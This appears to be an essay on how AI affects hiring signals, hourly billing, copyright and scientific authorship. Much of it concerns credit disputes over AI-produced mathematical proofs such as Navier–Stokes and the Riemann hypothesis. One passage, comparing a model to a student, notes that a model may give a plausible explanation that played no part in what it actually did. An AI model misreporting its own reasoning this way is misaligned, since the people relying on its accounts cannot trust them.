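Galdin and Silbert used pre-ChatGPT data to simulate a market in which proposals no longer help employers judge workers' ability. Employers hire the ablest workers less often, wages fall by 5%, and workers as a group lose 4% of what they gain from the site. Employers gain slightly, because lower wages more than make up for weaker hires. Able workers do badly because they tend to need higher pay, so they can't win by bidding low, and because track records on the site explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. The simulation probably overstates the damage, since it gives employers no new way to identify good workers, such as a paid trial.

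AI doesn't necessarily make such signals less informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview with empiricrafting, the economist Bo Cowgill explains that the effect depends on whose signals improve most. If able programmers gain far more from AI than others do, their applications will stand out more than before. The evidence so far suggests the opposite. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models helped weaker applicants most, but mainly with the standard passages of a cover letter, which matter less to recruiters, so these applicants did not get more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed a higher value on good letters written by people.

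The same problem can affect the work itself. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) analyses a market where employers can't distinguish a worker's own output from AI output that the worker has bought. A supervised test without AI would measure the wrong skill if the job is to direct a model. Someone hiring for Ana's job would learn more by watching candidates use a model and seeing whether they find a deliberate mistake.

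### Hourly billing

Lawyers, accountants and consultants often charge by the hour, which rewards effort directly. This protects them if a job turns out to be harder than expected, but gives them little reason to finish quickly. If Ana charges $100 an hour and AI cuts her time on a report from 40 hours to 4, her bill falls from $4,000 to $400. She would have to charge $1,000 an hour to earn the same for the report, so unless she can fill the other 36 hours with paid work, she has a reason to avoid AI or to lie about her time.

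The American Bar Association's ethics committee said in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, that lawyers who bill by the hour must bill for the time they actually spend. A lawyer who takes 15 minutes to instruct an AI to draft a document may bill for those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the AI saved. The committee was applying a 1993 opinion, under which a lawyer who reuses old research can't charge a second client for the original hours.

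The dispute is over flat fees. The ABA committee wrote that if AI makes a task much quicker, charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to law firms, found most of the opinion straightforward but called the part on fees concerning. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* accepts the rule on hourly bills, since the client agreed to pay for time, but argues that the committee was wrong about flat fees. A 2025 Virginia State Bar opinion is closer to the critics' view, treating a lawyer's time as only one of several factors in a reasonable fee.

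The critics are right that a flat fee is a price for a result. A lawyer who charges one loses money when the job takes longer than expected, so it seems unfair to take away the gain when it takes less time. The committee's view is more convincing for clients who don't know what they are buying. A company that hires lawyers every month can ask for other quotes, but someone getting divorced for the first time may agree to $4,000 without knowing that the work now takes four hours. Telling that client how the lawyer will do the work would solve much of this problem.

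Some judges still start from the hours worked when they set lawyers' fees, as the court did in the Anthropic settlement. If AI had halved those hours, that calculation would have halved the fee for the same $1.5 billion result.

Fixed prices are spreading for routine work. In 2025 England's solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts and charges as little as £2 for a reminder letter. Large clients can also demand lower prices. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that KPMG, which itself sells audits, had pressed its own auditor to pass on savings from AI. The auditor's fee fell from $416,000 to $357,000.

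Salaried employees have a weaker claim on the time saved. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, and only 3–7% of the resulting productivity gain showed up in their pay. Most of them spent the saved time on other work. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could take over long tasks, so the savings are probably much larger now, but that doesn't give employees a larger share of them. Wei Jiang and colleagues analyzed American time diaries up to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours and had less leisure. The effect was stronger in competitive markets, where workers have less power to keep the gains.

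Ana is therefore likely to keep the 36 hours only if she works for herself at a fixed price, and only until other analysts lower their prices. Under an hourly contract the client benefits, and under a salary her employer does.

### Exclusive rights when creating is cheap

All these contracts work only if the client can say in advance what he wants. The Academy gives the example of a researcher who is developing a technology that nobody can yet describe. If she works for a fixed salary and her employer owns whatever she invents, she has little financial reason to make it good. If she owns the invention, she can charge more for a better one. Ownership can replace a bonus, although she may then design something to suit many buyers instead of the one who needed it.

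Copyright gives a similar incentive to people who write before they have a buyer. Suppose Ben spends time worth $4,000 on a report that he will sell for $50 a copy, so he needs 80 buyers to break even. If a rival can copy it after a week and sell it for $1, Ben may sell only 20 copies and lose $3,000. If he expects this, he won't write the report. An exclusive right solves his problem, but readers who would have paid $10 and not $50 go without the report.

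Ana's report costs her $400, so she needs only eight buyers to recover the cost and makes a profit in the first week. An exclusive right would make later readers pay more for a report that she would have produced anyway. The US Copyright Office also saw too little need for incentives to recommend a new right for AI output. But the law can't easily use this reason to give Ben a right and deny Ana one, because readers can't tell their reports apart, and a shorter copyright for everyone would hurt Ben.

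The main counter-argument is that good work remains expensive even when drafts are cheap. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 market reports for almost nothing, pays analysts $100 to check each one, and finds 25 worth selling. The checking costs $100,000, or $4,000 per published report, which is what Ben's report cost. A rival can copy the 25 once they are published, without paying for any checks. The publisher therefore needs to recover the cost of selecting reports, just as Ben needed to recover the cost of writing his.

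This is a good argument that creating a work can still be expensive, but a weaker one for copyright. The publisher paid to find out which figures and conclusions were right, but copyright doesn't stop anyone from using them. A rival can have a model reword them for a few cents. Extending copyright to the text because checking it was expensive would bring back the sweat of the brow doctrine.

Drug law has a closer solution. Once a company has shown regulators that a new drug is safe and effective, US law generally keeps rivals from relying on its trial results for a period, usually five years for a new active ingredient, even if there is no patent. Rivals may run their own trials. The law rewards the checking without giving anyone ownership of the underlying facts. It has the same drawback as the English rule that a later compiler must count the milestones himself, because a rival who wants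 to enter early has to repeat work already done. Repeating a drug trial also exposes more patients to risk.

A publisher of market reports may not need a new right. It can sell subscriptions under contracts that forbid copying, and trade mark law stops rivals from using its name. A client about to build a factory may also pay $50 for a report he could get elsewhere for $1, if the publisher will answer his questions and compensate him for a wrong figure.

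## Names, disclosure and prizes in research

Journals rarely pay scientists for their papers, so the contracts and bonuses that could settle Ana's fee matter less in research. Scientists mostly get recognition from a paper, which later helps them win jobs, grants and prizes. Readers also use the names on a paper to see whom to ask when a result looks wrong. One list of names could serve both purposes as long as the people who did the research could also explain it. AI systems can now do much of the research but can't take responsibility for it.

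### Who counts as an author

The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of editors of leading medical journals. Under these rules, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

1. Contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. Draft the paper, or revise it critically for important intellectual content.
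3. Approve the final version.
4. Agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates any question about its accuracy.

People who meet only some of the conditions belong in the acknowledgements. None of the conditions concerns time or effort. If Ana wrote a scientific paper the way she wrote her report, she would qualify as an author, because critical revision counts as much as drafting.

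Soon after ChatGPT came out, a few journals published papers that named it as an author. Most publishers now follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors and holds that AI tools can't be authors. In *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow quotes COPE's reason, that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". They are not legal entities, so they also can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, gives a moral version of the argument and objects even to calling such agents "scientists". On this view, the people who use the agents must supervise them, disclose what they did and answer questions about the research.

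COPE's reason for excluding models from authorship concerns only accountability, so a model can do most of the work and still not be an author. The table applies the ICMJE's conditions to a model and to some other difficult cases.

| | Contributed | Drafted or revised | Approved the final version | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Often | Often | No | No |
| Researcher who directs a model and revises its drafts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
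| Co-author who died before the last draft | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
| One of 3,000 physicists on a paper | To one part | Perhaps | Yes | Mainly for that part |
| Company | Through its staff | Through its staff | Yes | Yes, in law |

Dead co-authors are a problem for COPE's argument that a model can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper or declare a conflict of interest. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős died in 1996, and new papers naming him as a co-author kept appearing for years. Journals usually allow this with a note, although a dead person can't do either of those things. A defender of COPE could reply that Erdős was answerable for his ideas when he had them and that his living co-authors took over the duty, whereas a model never had it. This reply works, but it shows that an author's name is sometimes there only to give credit, so COPE's argument doesn't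 justify denying a model credit in some other form.

A large collaboration can produce a paper that no single author could defend in full. Nearly 3,000 people, for example, signed the 2012 paper in which the ATLAS team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported the Higgs boson. The ICMJE advises that authors should know which of their colleagues is responsible for each part. That is a reasonable way to share accountability, but it fails if a model wrote a part of the paper that no author understands, however many people sign it.

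Hurshman and colleagues compare a researcher who uses AI to a senior author, typically the head of a laboratory, who may choose the question and criticise the drafts while students do the experiments and the writing. If senior authors deserve their place on a paper, so does someone who directs a model in the same way. The analogy holds for researchers who supervise closely, though the ICMJE does not accept general supervision or funding alone as grounds for authorship.

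The analogy is weaker in two respects. A professor can ask a student why she left out a measurement, and the student can remember and take the blame, but a model may produce a plausible reason that played no part in what it did. The professor also shares the credit with the student, whereas a researcher who works only with a model is the sole author. Fortnow imagines writing a paper by email with a student, then discovering that the student had mostly been pasting his emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. He would take the student off the paper, but he thinks it would feel strange to publish it under one name.

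### Three ways to sign an AI proof

Mathematics became the main testing ground in 2026 because AI systems began to settle famous problems with little human help. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The paper's only author was "OpenAI".

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Fortnow that the result was an achievement of the whole company and that nobody should single out the people "at the end of the funnel", who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Fortnow agreed about this paper. He compared it to the Higgs paper, which has the collaboration's name on the author line and the individual names at the end. He thought OpenAI should similarly list everyone who worked on the model and name someone to deal with the legal questions. One of his readers said OpenAI had left the names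 out as marketing ahead of a share sale.

A company can meet COPE's requirements because it can own copyright, sign licences and publish a correction. But the people who understand a proof may leave the company, so a reader with a question needs at least one person's name. Fortnow also thinks that OpenAI's claim to authorship would end once it released the model. Someone outside the company who solved a problem with it, even with a single prompt, would need to disclose the model's role but not name OpenAI as a co-author. The model's contribution would be the same before and after the release, but the people who built it would no longer choose the problem or check the answer.

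Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author on some papers, which journals that follow COPE would not allow. The best argument for doing so is accuracy, because a person's name on the paper would wrongly suggest that a person had the idea when none did. Stephen Thaler argued much the same when he refused to register his picture in India under his own name alone. There is also a precedent in mathematics, where Doron Zeilberger has credited his computer as Shalosh B. Ekhad since the 1980s. In 1990 a journal published a short proof with Ekhad as the only author, which did no harm because everyone knew Zeilberger would answer for it. But "Claude" is also the name of a product, so the credit goes to a company that sells it.

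A working group of 16 mathematicians and other scholars took the opposite position in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026. The group formed after a conference in Leiden in 2025. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, called the drafting "a long, arduous process", according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

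The signatories want credit and responsibility to stay with people, mainly because mathematicians judge merit by results for which specific authors take both, and because models often fail to cite the published work they draw on. AI, they write, "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". They also object to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts before anyone can evaluate them.

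In practice this rules out Claude as an author. It doesn't clearly rule out OpenAI, since a company is a group of people. Profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the number of AI proofs will presumably grow faster than the number of human ones, that this may unavoidably dilute the credit for human work, and that none of the recommendations addresses the problem. The objection is largely right about the rule on names. The drafters' more useful demand is that authors who use AI should look for the sources behind a result and say in the paper if they can't find them all.

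### How many mathematicians disclose AI use

Each of these positions relies on authors to say what AI did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *AI in math* that 4% of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged AI use in April 2026 and 25% did in August. It also found that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) describes a smaller count, made by hand. De Bie opened all 152 new preprints in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September. Of these, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, 8 reported using it only for language, typesetting or figures, 6 reported not using it, and 85 made no statement. He then emailed all the papers' authors to ask for a statement or to comment on the one they had, and 33 replied, some with AI-written messages.

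By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Disclosure has risen fast, but these figures do not form a continuous series. De Bie's 40% covers two fields in one week, just after the biggest AI result of the year so far. His category of mathematical use is also much broader than Epoch's "substantial contribution", which is why he found 35% and Epoch found 6%.

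None of the counts shows how many mathematicians use AI. In De Bie's sample, the share of papers that used it for mathematics could be from 35%, if none of the silent authors used it, to 91%, if all of them did. He suspects the lower figure is too low.

Other sciences seem to disclose much less. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) describes a Peking University study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76 disclosed using AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on it. The researchers suggest that authors fear stigma, which fits the experiments in which people trusted someone less for admitting AI use. Mathematicians may have less reason to fear disclosure, because a correct proof is correct whatever its origin. But the two sets of figures cover different years and different uses of AI, and those differences may explain part of the gap.

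Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements. He opens with his own, which lists his uses of a model, including finding words he could define but not remember. De Bie reports that Springer will require AI statements for new submissions by the end of 2026. De Bie wants authors to name the model, the theorem or lemma it helped with, and whether they used it to explore, prove or review.

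Some authors refuse to name the model. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, also thinks that a public statement should normally describe what the tools did and not advertise a product. Linux developers have had a similar argument over the "Assisted-by" line. A referee checking a proof gains little from knowing the model's name. The name matters more when the model's maker also funded the research or gave the author early access, and De Bie wants authors always to disclose such support.

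### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Even a detailed statement may leave out where an idea came from, as a dispute in September 2026 showed. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that it does not, because a fluid pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in a finite time.

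Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working together on closely related problems for almost a year. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, put all their drafts into Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set its new model to work on all the open ones. The model's agents had the proof about 88 hours later. Willison (2026) quotes both sides at length in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents took part and that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

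Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions or given it access to them. By his account, OpenAI did not answer the question about training but told him that the model did not look up user data. OpenAI later said that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It thought it unlikely, but possible, that its models had improved partly thanks to the two men's usage data, stripped of identifying details. Buckmaster said he was making no accusation, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

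OpenAI's answer is probably as much as it could honestly say, but nobody outside the company can test it. Anyone can check the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its language, but as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, that can't settle where the ideas came from.

The rumour also complicates credit. It prompted OpenAI's effort, so on the marginal-product measure the pair's unpublished work contributed a great deal, even if none of their ideas reached the model. Mathematicians don't make someone an author for showing that a problem can be solved, since that supplies no step of the proof. But Willison wonders whether a rumour is now enough to make a company spend millions to solve a problem first. If it is, mathematicians have a reason to keep quiet until they publish. Jim Portegies, who convened the Leiden group, told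 Scientific American that commercial interest already makes people working on AI proofs "retreat behind closed doors".

The two sides also disagreed about authorship. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered to wait for him to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies trying to take away Alpöge's credit for his own work and apologises for one remark. OpenAI has recognised Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. If neither man's work went into OpenAI's proof, neither had a claim to be named as an author, and Alpöge's employer was a poor reason to treat them differently.

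People outside both teams may have the strongest claim to more credit. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) names Fan Zheng alongside them and notes that OpenAI's paper cites their work. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

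By custom, the person who completes a proof gets credit for the theorem, even if most of the work was already done, and a mathematician who only devised the strategy gets a citation. This made some sense when the last part was usually the hardest. If a company can supply that part in 88 hours, the strategy is scarcer than the proof, and mathematicians should give it a larger share of the credit.

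Biologists had a similar dispute in the same month. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his team had shared "essentially the same finding" with Claude before publishing it. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them. This denial is firmer than OpenAI's, but outsiders can't test it either. Two groups searching the same public databases could easily find the same system, so the overlap is weak evidence of copying.

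### Recording who found a result and who checked it

An author's name used to imply that the author had both found the result and checked it. Several proposals would record finding and checking separately. The Leiden group treats responsibility for correctness and the duty to trace sources as separate obligations, and De Bie's model statement distinguishes proving from reviewing. Many journals already ask authors to sort their contributions into 14 standard roles, with separate roles for conceiving the work and validating it. Linux developers can add "Suggested-by", "Reviewed-by" and "Tested-by" lines to a patch.

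Here is what such a record might contain for three results from 2026.

| Result | Who or what found it | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | An OpenAI model | OpenAI researchers |
| Navier–Stokes flows can break down under a smooth force | OpenAI's agents, with a strategy close to one that mathematicians had published | Lean, after another OpenAI model translated the proof |
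| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge, working with Claude | Lean |

The last result concerns a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November in four pages on his own website, along with 17 million lines of Lean code. No human has read all of the code. By his estimate, a human-readable version would run to more than 250,000 pages.

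Lean's check is better evidence that the proof is correct than a referee's approval would be, but people still have to confirm that the statement Lean verified is the one they care about. Scientific American noted in September that the Clay Institute's problem, as written, allows an outside force, whereas many experts had always pictured a fluid without one. Those experts could accept every line of OpenAI's proof and still say that it answered a different question. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof that the equations can break down without any force.

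A separate record of checking would also credit work that hardly anyone notices now. Someone who spent a year turning part of the Riemann proof into an argument others could follow would not have discovered the proof, but would have explained that part in a way the 17 million lines do not. The record depends on honesty, however, and falsely claiming to have checked a proof is easier than falsely claiming to have found one.

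ArXiv, the site where most mathematicians post their preprints, already made every author responsible for a paper's whole content, however they produced it. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for papers with clear evidence that the authors had not checked what a model wrote, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks to its user. The authors face a one-year ban, after which they can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. Like the courts that fine lawyers for invented citations, arXiv can impose the penalty without proving that anyone used AI or objecting to its use. The penalty catches only authors who leave obvious traces, so a false lemma in fluent prose would probably get through.

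### What mathematicians should get credit for

Guo proposes judging mathematicians by what remains after subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the person did it by hand. Mathematicians would get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for it. This compares the mathematician with a readily available replacement, as an employer might compare Ana with another analyst who uses the same model. It is a sensible way to judge what a paper adds to knowledge, but the result depends on when the paper is judged. A lemma that took someone a year could earn no credit if standard tools can reproduce it by the time a journal publishes it.

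The proposal is less suitable for hiring. A student who proves a theorem unaided has shown ability, even if a model could have proved it in an hour, but it is hard to know that she had no help. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) suggest that departments rely more on talks, discussion, oral exams and mentoring, and stop treating papers as decisive evidence. They want the profession to move away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. Watching someone explain a proof restores some of the evidence colleagues had when they saw the work take shape, though it favours people who speak well.

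In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether people or AI make the discoveries. Someone can accept this goal and still care about credit, because young mathematicians need it to get jobs.

Students at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest to solve open problems, with AI companies as sponsors. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that several thousand people signed a letter against it, worried that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads". OpenAI dropped out, and Anthropic and the organisers parted ways. The two sides then agreed on a new contest to find better proofs of old results. Since nobody could claim to be first to prove these, contestants would compete on how well they understood and explained them.

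### Who would win a Millennium Prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules date from 2018 and don't mention AI. Under the *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must appear in a suitable publication, normally a refereed journal, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must have come to accept it. The Institute then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people to examine it. It can give the prize to one person, divide it among several solvers or their heirs, or give no prize. It doesn't have to explain its decision, and it keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years unless its board and scientific advisers agree otherwise.

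The rules suit the Navier–Stokes dispute better than one might expect. The Institute must pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others had already published, and it may include those people in the award, which would allow it to reward Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If it can't decide who deserves the credit, it may award nothing.

OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. This is a smaller concession than it seems, because the Institute doesn't accept submissions and chooses the winners itself. It has awarded one Millennium Prize, in 2010, to the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman for proving the Poincaré conjecture. He refused it, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had built on, deserved as much credit.

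The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and said it expected that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. It acknowledged that it had written the rules when computers and formal proofs were much less developed, but said that their principles still held. Those principles concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The Institute did not say who, if anyone, would be paid.

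Lean has verified that the proof is correct, but a prize would probably have to wait until people understand it. The rules also require a publication that referees can review, and no referee can read 250,000 pages. The Institute can relax that requirement if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. The Institute refers to winners as persons, which seems to exclude Claude, but Alpöge could qualify if the Institute sees him as something like a senior author. A patent examiner would find his claim harder to accept, because nobody had a definite and complete idea of a 17-million-line proof.

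Two people might deserve recognition for the same theorem, one for directing the search and another for making the result intelligible. The rules allow the Institute to divide a prize among solvers, but it is unclear whether someone who explains a proof after Lean has verified it counts as a solver. The prize money gives AI companies little incentive, since OpenAI spent several times that amount on its proof. It could still encourage mathematicians to explain proofs if the Institute decided to count explanation toward the prize.

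Arts prizes have been quicker to make rules about AI. Since 2023, the Grammy awards have accepted music with AI elements only if the human contribution is meaningful, and only people can win. The organisers of the Oscars said in 2025 that using AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances, then ruled in 2026 that acting awards are only for human performances and writing awards only for scripts written by people. The organisers of New Zealand's main book awards disqualified two books in 2025 because their covers contained AI-generated images. Excluding AI makes more sense for an acting award than for a mathematical prize, because the judges are honouring the performance itself. But the New Zealand rule penalised writers for their publisher's choice of cover, which was unrelated to who had written the books.
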